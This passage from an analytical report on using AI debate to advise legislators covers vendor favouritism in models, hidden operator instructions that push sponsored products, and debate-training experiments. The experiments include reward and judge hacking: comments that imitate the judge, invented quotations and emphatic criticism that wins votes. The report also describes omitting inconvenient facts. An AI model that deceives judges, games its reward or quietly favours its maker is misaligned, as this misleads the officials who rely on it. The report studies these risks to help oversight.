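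Even with opposed payoffs, both debaters may welcome confusion if they hold different beliefs. For example, A and B might each expect a confused committee to side with them, though only one of them can be right. This should rarely happen in self-play, because copies of one model mostly share the same beliefs, but assistants from different vendors may not share them.

### A payoff with three parts

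A simple model shows how an assistant can argue sincerely against its opponent and still leave the most important flaw alone. Let *p* be the assistant's chance of winning, *q* the official's approval of it, and *v* how well the outcome serves its vendor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant acts as if it were maximising

payoff = α*p* + β*q* + γ*v*,

where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. Ideal debate training would make α equal to 1 and the other two zero. The approval term stands for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the cost of accuracy.

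Suppose assistant A's case for the flood barrier depends on an automated forecasting system that closes the gates before a storm surge. Assistant B has noticed that A greatly overstates how reliable such systems are. The committee's chair likes the plan, and B's vendor sells similar forecasting systems. In this invented example, pointing out the flaw raises B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, but it lowers the chair's approval from 0.8 to 0.7 and the value of the outcome to the vendor from 0.7 to 0.4.

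| Weights on winning, approval and vendor | Payoff for speaking up | Payoff for silence | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Points out the flaw |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 | Points out the flaw |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Points out the flaw |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | Keeps quiet |

With these numbers, B keeps quiet whenever β + 3γ is greater than α. This happens in the last row, even though winning still has the largest weight. B would go on arguing against the barrier, perhaps very well, on grounds such as cost or silt. The members would read a lively debate with no sign that B had left out its best point. Even a correct verdict does not determine which true points a debater chose to present, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

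The model doesn't require an assistant to calculate anything, or to want anything in the way a person does. The weights summarise how its answers change when the stakes change. One can estimate the vendor's weight by asking the same question twice with a different company's name in it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind in *Value Leakage*. When they attribute a value to an AI model, they mean that it explains the answers in their tests, and they don't assume that a model that favours its maker in one situation always does.

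### When the question concerns the vendor

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) measured how favourably models discuss their own makers. Finke and Casper took 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 different prompts. Other models graded how favourable each reply was. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own company, after adjusting for how favourable each model is in general and how bad each story is. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a company's models always defended it and always condemned its rivals.

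Models from four companies favoured their makers, with estimates of 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. The estimates for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero and could easily be chance. Finke and Casper think the figures understate how biased the models are, because no usable model could come anywhere near 1.

In one of the most extreme replies, Grok 4.3 discussed a blog post about how an earlier Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The user asked whether this was a reason to deal with xAI differently. Grok replied that no change was needed and praised the company for its openness. Most replies were much less blatant, and neither a reader nor a committee could detect the pattern from a single conversation.

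Finke and Casper don't know why the four companies' models do this. A company might intend it or cause it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing, or a model might develop the tendency without anyone intending it. Public commitments don't rule it out. OpenAI's published rules forbid its assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own. In its published rules, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed, but also to be cautious about harm to Anthropic that results from Claude's actions. For all four companies, the newest model tested was the least partial. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

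Betley and colleagues found a similar bias in a less obvious place. In their test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank vendors because they developed their tests mainly on Claude. Many of the biases were also small. Bias can also depend on the task, as OpenAI's models slightly favoured their maker when discussing news stories but not when answering the investment question. An official therefore can't assume that a vendor's model is biased on every question about the vendor, or that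 it is neutral on any given one.

#### Two products from one vendor

In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, but the zero-sum reward makes them opponents. A committee might instead stage its debate between two finished assistants from the same company, perhaps because it has a contract with only one company. These assistants have no such reward, so if both serve the company's interest, neither has a reason to expose what the other does for it.

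Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as an old Claude model's than to answers labeled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Grading is a different task from debating, but a debater also has to assess its opponent's answer before it can decide what to attack. If the name of a related model makes the answer look better, the debater may miss flaws that it would have found under another name.

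#### Rival vendors with something in common

Systems from different vendors should do better when the question is about one of those vendors. B has no obvious reason to protect A's maker, and Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to consider using systems from more than one company. This advice works less well when the vendors have a shared interest. Suppose the committee moves from flood barriers to a bill that would make AI companies liable for bad advice. The makers of A and B compete for customers, but both may want the bill to fail.

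One reply that Finke and Casper quote contains both the rivalry and the common interest. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had improperly taken its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model's answer was no. It cited lawsuits that OpenAI itself faces for taking copyrighted data, and it cautioned against regulation that follows "competitive panic". A debate between the two companies' models might well have brought out the lawsuits, but it is less clear that it would have produced a good case for regulation.

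These studies can't measure the size of such a shared lean. Finke and Casper compare each company's models with other companies' models on the same stories, so any leniency towards the industry that all the models shared would cancel out. Betley and colleagues also vary the company and look for a difference, so their test would also miss it. Two assistants could score zero on both tests and still both leave out the best argument for the bill.

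Procurement raises the same difficulty. If a committee asks two assistants which of their makers' products to buy, each may have a reason to find fault with the other's, but that reason disappears if the committee asks whether to buy an AI product at all.

Vendors can also share an interest when they have no view on the question. Finding an error in an opponent's argument takes computing time, and the vendor usually pays for it. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports that Aengus Bridgman, a political scientist at McGill University, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies try to minimise the effort their chatbots spend on each query. His colleague Taylor Owen said that in the last three weeks of Quebec's election campaign, 39 per cent of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website built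 by AI. Almost all of the province's newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles. Owen saw no ill intent. The same newsrooms would have blocked a second vendor's chatbot, and that vendor would have had the same reason to have its chatbot stop searching once it had a plausible answer.

### Instructions that officials don't see

Companies other than the vendor can also influence an assistant. A business that builds a product on someone else's model is called an operator. It usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Sometimes the vendor is its own operator. Finke and Casper recall that xAI's head of engineering said a change to the system prompt had made Grok refuse queries that turned up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

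*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a mild commercial instruction. It repeated experiments by Wu and colleagues, who had found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. The system prompt described the model as a travel assistant whose website had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

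Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 17 to 81 per cent, and the highest was for a model released in 2026. In another test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored one in 42 per cent of trials, and in about 72 per cent of those cases they didn't make the sponsorship clear.

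Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This simple remedy is encouraging for officials, but a flight has a price and a departure time that fit easily into a table, while the benefits of a flood barrier depend on disputed estimates, and a biased assistant could choose which ones to include. Maier and colleagues also describe a test that their remedy does not solve. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the OpenAI models named one to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

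A shared operator can steer both assistants in a staged debate towards the same outcome, even if they come from rival vendors. If the committee reaches A and B through one consultancy's software, for example, a single system prompt could steer both towards the consultancy's clients. An institution can remove this risk by running the models on its own platform and writing the system prompt itself, but that doesn't remove any biases the vendors trained into the models.

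These experiments show what models will do when an operator asks. They are not evidence that operators are secretly selling policy advice. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), most advertising on AI assistants now appears in labelled units separate from the answer. ChatGPT may show advertisements below its responses to users on its free and cheapest plans. No company publicly describes an open auction for placing sponsored content inside the text of an answer. The worry is about how the business might develop. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a less suitable product for the user, and notes that the American senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards.

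### Does competition make the vendors adversaries?

A sensible reply is that vendors compete for contracts and reputation. If B's assistant exposes a blunder by A's in front of a parliamentary committee, its maker looks good and may win the next contract. On this view, competition between vendors creates the opposition that debate training would have created, and officials only need to invite rivals.

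*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. In its example, a doctor consults several medical models. Each model's goals combine good treatment for the patient with a bias toward the drugs of the company that made or sponsored it, so no single model has the doctor's goals. But if every drug company has a model in the market, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' goals matches the doctor's.

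The general result assumes that some weighted average of the vendors' objectives is close to the user's objective. If the two differ by at most ε, and a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, then at every equilibrium between the models' designers she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model.

Any designer could switch to a model that gave the user all the information she needed, and she would then choose the best action. At an equilibrium, no designer gains by switching, so each must like the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome of that action. The user's objective is roughly an average of the designers' objectives, so the equilibrium outcome can't be much worse for her than the best one.

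The argument depends on the biases cancelling out. Suppose the committee is choosing among A's flood-forecasting software, B's software, and hiring two hydrologists. The values in this table are invented.

| Option | Value to the committee | Value to vendor A | Value to vendor B | Average for the vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A's software | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Buy B's software | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
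| Hire hydrologists | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first two rows, the vendors' average matches the committee's values. If the committee were about to buy B's software by mistake, vendor A would gain by revealing the truth. The third row does not match. The hydrologists are the committee's best option, but both vendors rank them last, so no weighting of the vendors' values can put them first. Each vendor would rather its rival made a sale than have the committee buy nothing, so neither gains by mentioning the hydrologists.

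Collina and colleagues expect their assumption to become easier to satisfy as more models with different aims enter the market. In their test with opinion polls, a weighted mix of models' answers could match people's views better than any single model did. That is a good reason to consult several vendors. But adding a third AI company to the table above wouldn't help the hydrologists if it also sold software, while adding an adviser with a stake in hiring people would.

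Even when the biases cancel out, the market's reward differs from the reward in debate training in who receives it, how soon it arrives, and whether it depends on exposing errors.

A contract pays the company, not the assistant that argued before the committee. The assistant will argue differently in future only if the company retrains or replaces it. Collina and colleagues likewise treat the designers as the strategic players. Each designer fixes a model and releases it before the user asks anything. Competition can therefore affect which assistants reach the committee, but it has no further effect on them once they are there. Collina and colleagues also note that their designers want to influence what the user does, whereas a debater in the 2018 game wants only to win.

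A politician can discipline a human adviser through reputation or a contract, because the adviser has interests of their own. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) argues that a language model has no such interests, so neither reputation nor a contract can correct its faults. This is right about the model during a consultation, but it is too strong as an objection to market rivalry, because the vendor does have interests and can change the next version.

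The reward also comes much later than in debate training. A government may renew a contract after a year or more, when the vendor has probably replaced the model that took part in the debate. The renewal is a single decision about thousands of uses, most of which had nothing to do with debate, so whether B mentioned the flaw in A's forecast will hardly affect it.

Most importantly, commercial success may not depend on exposing errors. A government chooses a supplier for its price, its security and how much the staff like using the product. If B doesn't mention a flaw and the committee doesn't find it, nobody can penalize B for leaving it out. Collina and colleagues get a strong guarantee in a version of their model where the user tries all the vendors and then signs a contract with the best one. But that user can work out how well each model would serve her, and a committee that could do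 this would have much less need of a debate.

Lucau and Voicu's results suggest how hard it is for legislators to tell which model is more accurate. They asked six models to reconstruct the official reasons behind 15 Romanian law proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 all scored about 4.6 out of 5 for overall similarity to the official text. On factual accuracy, however, Claude Haiku scored 4.09 and the GPT-5 versions scored 4.25 and 4.40. Claude Haiku's weaker answers had the right structure and the right kinds of argument, but contained invented article numbers and wrong dates. A legislator in a hurry might well prefer the more fluent of two such answers, and Lucau and Voicu add that prices and general benchmark scores don't help buyers choose. The sample is small and another model did the grading, but the problem is general, because customers can only reward accuracy they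 are able to notice.

Commercial rivalry could even discourage AI systems from exposing each other's errors. Irving and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, debaters gain nothing by taking past debates into account, because they never have a gain to share. Vendors, by contrast, meet in the same market year after year, and both lose if officials come to distrust AI advice. A company that trained its assistant to find fault with rival assistants would have to expect the same treatment in return. Even without an agreement, each company might find it more profitable to produce an assistant that avoids criticizing its rivals.

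The reply from competition is strongest when a committee has already decided to buy and is comparing two vendors' products. One company's sale is then nearly the other's loss, so even slight loyalty to its maker would push each assistant to look for weaknesses in the rival product. In the flood barrier case, neither vendor has much to gain from the committee's decision, so there is little reason to fear commercial bias in what the assistants say. For the same reason, neither vendor profits if one assistant exposes the other, and the committee will get only as much criticism as the assistants' training happens to make them offer.

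## Optimal play: what training for debate achieves, and what it does not

An assistant with a strong incentive to win a debate may still argue badly. From the start of the primes debate, Bob wants Alice to lose, but if he names the wrong half one time in ten, most of her lies survive a long debate. The flood-barrier committee would therefore like to know how close its two assistants come to optimal play.

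Debaters that come closer to optimal play get better at whatever their judge rewards, which is the same as getting better at telling the truth only if the judge is good. Against a judge who overrates confident prose, for example, the best move is to write confident prose.

### Strong play without any training

Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper included one small experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its bright pixels, picked at random. On its own, it identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time.

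Two debaters could see the whole image. One had to claim the true digit and the other a false one. After both had stated their digits, they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick ones that made a 4 look like a 9. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. When the judge saw only four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. An image counted as a win only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies about it, so the task was about as hard as picking the right digit out of ten.

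These debaters were untrained and chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have turned out well so far. Before each move, the program explored 10,000 continuations and used the judge's network to evaluate how each one ended.

The premise of optimal play therefore requires optimisation against the judge, which can come from training, search or best-of-N (sampling N arguments and keeping the one a judge model rates most convincing). An ordinary staged debate includes none of these. A search that tries 10,000 continuations for each of six moves needs 60,000 verdicts for a single game, more than any group of legislators could supply. The staff could build a model to imitate the legislators' verdicts, but the search would then also find arguments that exploit the model's mistakes.

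The rule against changing one's answer helped the honest side. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. A committee can easily copy this rule by asking each assistant for its recommendation before the argument starts and not letting it switch.

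Strong play still left the judge wrong about one image in nine. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. More skill wouldn't have helped, because the rules excluded the decisive evidence. A committee that limits rebuttals to 200 words or doesn't accept attachments could accidentally exclude decisive evidence too.

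### Training debaters to persuade

Search is much harder with sentences, which can continue in countless ways, so later researchers trained their debaters. One early design, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, combined self-play debaters with a judge trained on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training their debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. They describe the Anthropic design as the only earlier attempt to train debaters for this purpose, and say it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

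Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater was assigned one to defend. At every turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The program played the debate to its end from each, and training made the model more likely to give the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's answer. The reward depended only on the judge's confidence, not on whether that answer was correct.

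When Arnesen and colleagues trained a model for debate, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The judge didn't improve when they trained a model for consultancy, the comparison case in which an AI system argues to the judge with no opponent.

The two kinds of training also produced different habits. By the end, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the speeches. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, but for the consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Apparently, the debaters had learned to produce evidence that persuades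 judges in general, while the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed very little. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time with debates, and 75 per cent of the time when it read speeches for both sides by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. It also did as well on debates with a single round, where neither side could reply, as on debates with two. The experiment therefore hardly tests the central claim that lies are hard to defend once an opponent attacks them.

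Because the sides were assigned, training could improve the speeches but not the model's own answers, which the original plan was meant to improve.

### Training that improves the answers

The best evidence on answers comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right, voting eight times. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training updates the debating model from both sides of the debate but leaves the judge unchanged.

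The baseline was the same training without Bob. In both cases, Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in whatever determines its score. The debate version is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

With debate, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline. A third model, rewarded directly for correct answers, reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that model. The gain of about two percentage points is small and comes from only four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability above 99 per cent that debate has the higher peak, but they admit that this is overconfident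 because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference came after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to add comments written to look like the judge's or Bob's. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful than the higher peak. When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

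#### Rewards against instructions

Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers. At first she did, though she sometimes gave herself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the prompt, and her accuracy rose to about the same peak as before. This also happened without Bob, so debate was only partly responsible, although the judge again stayed reliable for longer with him. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A harmful habit acquired in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

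The reward overrode a good instruction just as easily. Bob's usual prompt was to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded that Alice was right early in training, but rarely did by the end, because he earned more reward when the judge rejected her answer. Prompting him instead to find the strongest evidence against her led to the same behaviour.

The committee's assistants resemble Alice and Bob before this training. They will probably take on the roles their prompts describe, and an instruction to concede good points may work better on them than on the trained Bob. But Bob learned through practice which criticisms persuade a judge, and the assistants haven't had that practice.

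It is unclear how much of that practice a critic needs. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried critics that stayed fixed while Alice learned, and the results were no better than the baseline. They conclude that Bob has to learn alongside her. But they also cite a best-of-N study in which optimising the critic added little. If a fixed critic is nearly as good as one that learns, a staged debate loses less by using assistants that never trained against each other.

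### When the winning move misleads the judge

The DeepMind result depended on a limit on how much Bob could write. In early runs without one, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the game balanced. Even at the 150-word limit, though, Bob started using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players. The limit also makes subtle errors harder to point out, since explaining one may take more than 150 words.

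Bob behaved worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim that she had misread the question, with key phrases in capitals, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge became more reliable and her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge, although her replies also filled up with capitals and accusations. A committee without hydrologists is in much the same position as this judge, because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what the debaters say.

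Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the judge did get worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on school competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training, and with the small judge they improved more than they did without a critic. But the judge's verdicts became less accurate. It rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

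A proposer can learn from such a judge as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, even if it rejects most solutions of both kinds. The invented figures below show how the answers and the verdicts can move in opposite directions.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's answers that are correct | 70% | 85% |
| Chance that the judge accepts a correct answer | 90% | 30% |
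| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer | 40% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are right | 81% | 39% |

Late in training, a correct answer wins 30 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent, so the reward still favours correct mathematics. The proposer's answer is correct 85 per cent of the time, but the verdict is right only about 39 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.9). Someone who accepts the proposer's answer without seeing a debate is therefore right more often than someone who reads the debate and believes the verdict.

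A training run can therefore succeed while its debates mislead the judge. This does no harm under the 2018 plan, in which the user sees only the answer, but it would ruin a staged debate, where the members act as the judge and rely on the debate itself for advice. If a vendor tells the committee that its assistant has been through debate training, the staff should ask whether the training made the assistant's answers more accurate, its judges more accurate, or both. More accurate answers are a reason to ask the assistant questions, but there is reason to have it argue in front of the members only if judges became more accurate.

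Wells and colleagues' results are preliminary, and the main comparison comes from a single run of each version. They blame the judge hacking largely on their rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by cutting short its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own experiment used harder problems and word limits, and its judge remained much more reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review both experiments. They call debate promising as a training method but say that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is still an open challenge.

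Another DeepMind result suggests why the problem is hard to fix. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for correct answers did much better on the problems they had practised than on new ones. For models rewarded for pleasing the judge, without a critic, the smaller training set widened this gap only a little. Each problem needs its own mathematics, but a judge's weaknesses are probably much the same from one problem to the next, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on others.

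### What a one-billion-parameter model can show

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a more discouraging experiment. They tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and Bob gives each a probability. Alice and Bob both started from Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, and debated questions about long reading passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the smallest claims.

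Bob's training used the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is his probability and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 either way and gives the judge no information. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, Bob's estimates were all close to 0.5, even though he could see the passage. Alice's smaller claims had also drifted from the claim they were meant to support, so resolving them would not have answered the question.

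The two small models that Guan and Hou trained seem never to have become good enough at the game to find a strategy, honest or dishonest. The prover's behaviour hardly moved away from that of the untrained model, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent without a clear trend. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models converge to "degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria, but the prover could scarcely have learned to exploit the estimator if it had learned almost nothing.

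They argue that the failure is structural, because the rewards the theory describes don't give the learning algorithm a signal it can follow. That may be true, and the theory does have this gap, since it shows that good strategies exist but not that training will find them. But their experiment can't separate this explanation from simpler ones. They list the small models, the shallow debates and the unreliable checks on the smallest claims among their limitations, and they didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters and got similar results, but the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

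The game depends on breaking questions into relevant parts, so a one-billion-parameter model that can't do this is a poor test of it. The experiment does show that setting up the right incentives isn't enough to produce good debaters, but it provides very little evidence about what a current commercial model would learn from the same game.

### Stable play and optimal play

Irving and colleagues ask separately whether debaters close to optimal play are honest and whether training can get them that close. They say the answer to the first question depends largely on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with the exposure of a flaw. Bob's behaviour in the DeepMind experiment fits this. When he had no serious objection to a solution, he complained that the question was ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real or could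 be complex. This rarely won him a majority of the judge's votes, but it sometimes won him a few, and his reward depended on his share of the votes.

On the second question, "AI safety via debate" raises the concern that training could cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to expose lies. It suggests training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages, which can prevent such cycles but isn't certain to. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, used such a pool, and later versions worked without one.

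Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Bob until about 25 per cent. After that, the win rates were fairly steady, with no clear sign of cycling. This is encouraging, though they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable.

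Steady win rates don't show that the debaters had reached optimal play. Both could have stopped improving well short of it, and versions from neighbouring stages of one run are likely to argue in similar ways. A more demanding test would freeze a debater and train a new opponent only to beat it. In a zero-sum game where the players also swap roles, an optimal player wins at least half the time against anyone. If the new opponent held the debater to a 30 per cent win rate, the debater would be at least 20 percentage points short of optimal. The 67 per cent win rate that Arnesen and colleagues report shows only that their model had become better than its own earlier versions, which can happen while a model is still far from optimal.

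Bob also seems to have been better at recognising correct solutions than at convincing the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues trained him separately to say whether a solution was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they then rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway. If a debater can recognise the truth but can't get the judge to accept it, more practice at debating may not help much.

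The evidence so far supports a fairly modest view of debate training. On mathematics problems with checkable answers and under a tight word limit, it has made one model slightly more accurate and much less likely to exploit its judge. Kenton and colleagues describe subjective questions as harder, because a judge with no definite answer to check against may struggle to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Whether to build a flood barrier is partly a subjective question, and an assistant given only that mathematics training would have no demonstrated skill at answering it.

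### Equal and unequal debaters

If both sides played optimally, they would also be equally skilled. Otherwise, a gap in skill can decide the debate. Even in self-play, one role can have an advantage. In the DeepMind runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate, although the same model played both Bob and Alice.

The 2018 paper borrows a remedy for uneven roles from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points as compensation. A judge who gives debaters graded scores could award a similar bonus. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, which are a network's internal signals. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Sharing activations is natural in self-play, where one developer has access to both sides, but two rival vendors are unlikely to open their models to each other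 for a committee hearing.

Competing commercial models can differ considerably in how well they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compares several that debated each other, with results averaged over both assignments of sides. OpenAI's o3 had a better than 60 per cent chance of beating each of the others. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking is out of date, but a committee has no reason to assume that today's models are evenly matched.

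A rough calculation shows what effect such a gap could have. Suppose the honest side wins 70 per cent of debates between equally skilled debaters, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that skill multiplies the odds, as in chess's Elo ratings. A debater that beats its rival 60 per cent of the time when neither has the better case then multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5.

| Stronger debater's chance when neither has the better case | Honest side wins if it is the stronger | Honest side wins if it is the weaker |
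|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal debaters) | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 61% |
| 70% | 84% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |

The honest side still usually wins at 60 per cent, even when it has the weaker assistant, but at 70 per cent the advantage in skill cancels out the advantage of being right. The figures are invented, but they show why the members need to know which assistant argues better before they can judge how strongly a win suggests that the winning side is right.

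Public rankings of general ability may not show whether two assistants are equally good at debating. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies games between unequal players, in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a usually weaker "Guard". It gives each model separate ratings as Houdini and as Guard, and models skill at a particular game as a line that is flat for the weakest models, rises with general ability over a middle range, and flattens out again for the strongest. If debating follows a similar pattern, assistants with quite different benchmark scores could debate equally well, while a small difference in scores on the steep part of the line could mean a large difference in debating skill.

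Swapping the order in which the assistants speak doesn't fix a difference in skill. *When Order Matters* (2026) examines discussions among three AI agents, one strong and two weak. The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. As the gap in ability grew, the advantage of speaking first shrank, but the strong agent's overall influence increased. Changing the order therefore corrects least when the agents are most unequal. The final answers also became more accurate as the gap grew. A dominant agent helps when it is right, which was more likely here because the strong agent was by definition the more accurate one. In a debate over the barrier, the better arguer might be on the wrong side.

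The debaters' strength relative to the judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, on coding and logic tasks, criticism from an untrained critic helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. If two evenly matched assistants both knew less about estuaries than the members' own engineers, their debate would be balanced but of little value.

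The committee can get equally skilled debaters without any training by running two copies of one assistant, as Carro and colleagues did in their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. But neither copy has an incentive to expose a bias towards its vendor, while rival products may differ in skill. Officials who choose between finished products therefore have to decide which problem is worse. Debate training avoids this trade-off because it gives the two sides the same weights and opposite rewards.

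## Honest positions being easier to defend: evidence from debaters not trained to debate

Two copies of one assistant argue equally well, but equal skill favours the truth only if the truth is easier to argue for. The central claim of the 2018 paper is that, in debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this holds depends on the judge, the question and the debaters' skill, whether or not that skill came from debate training.

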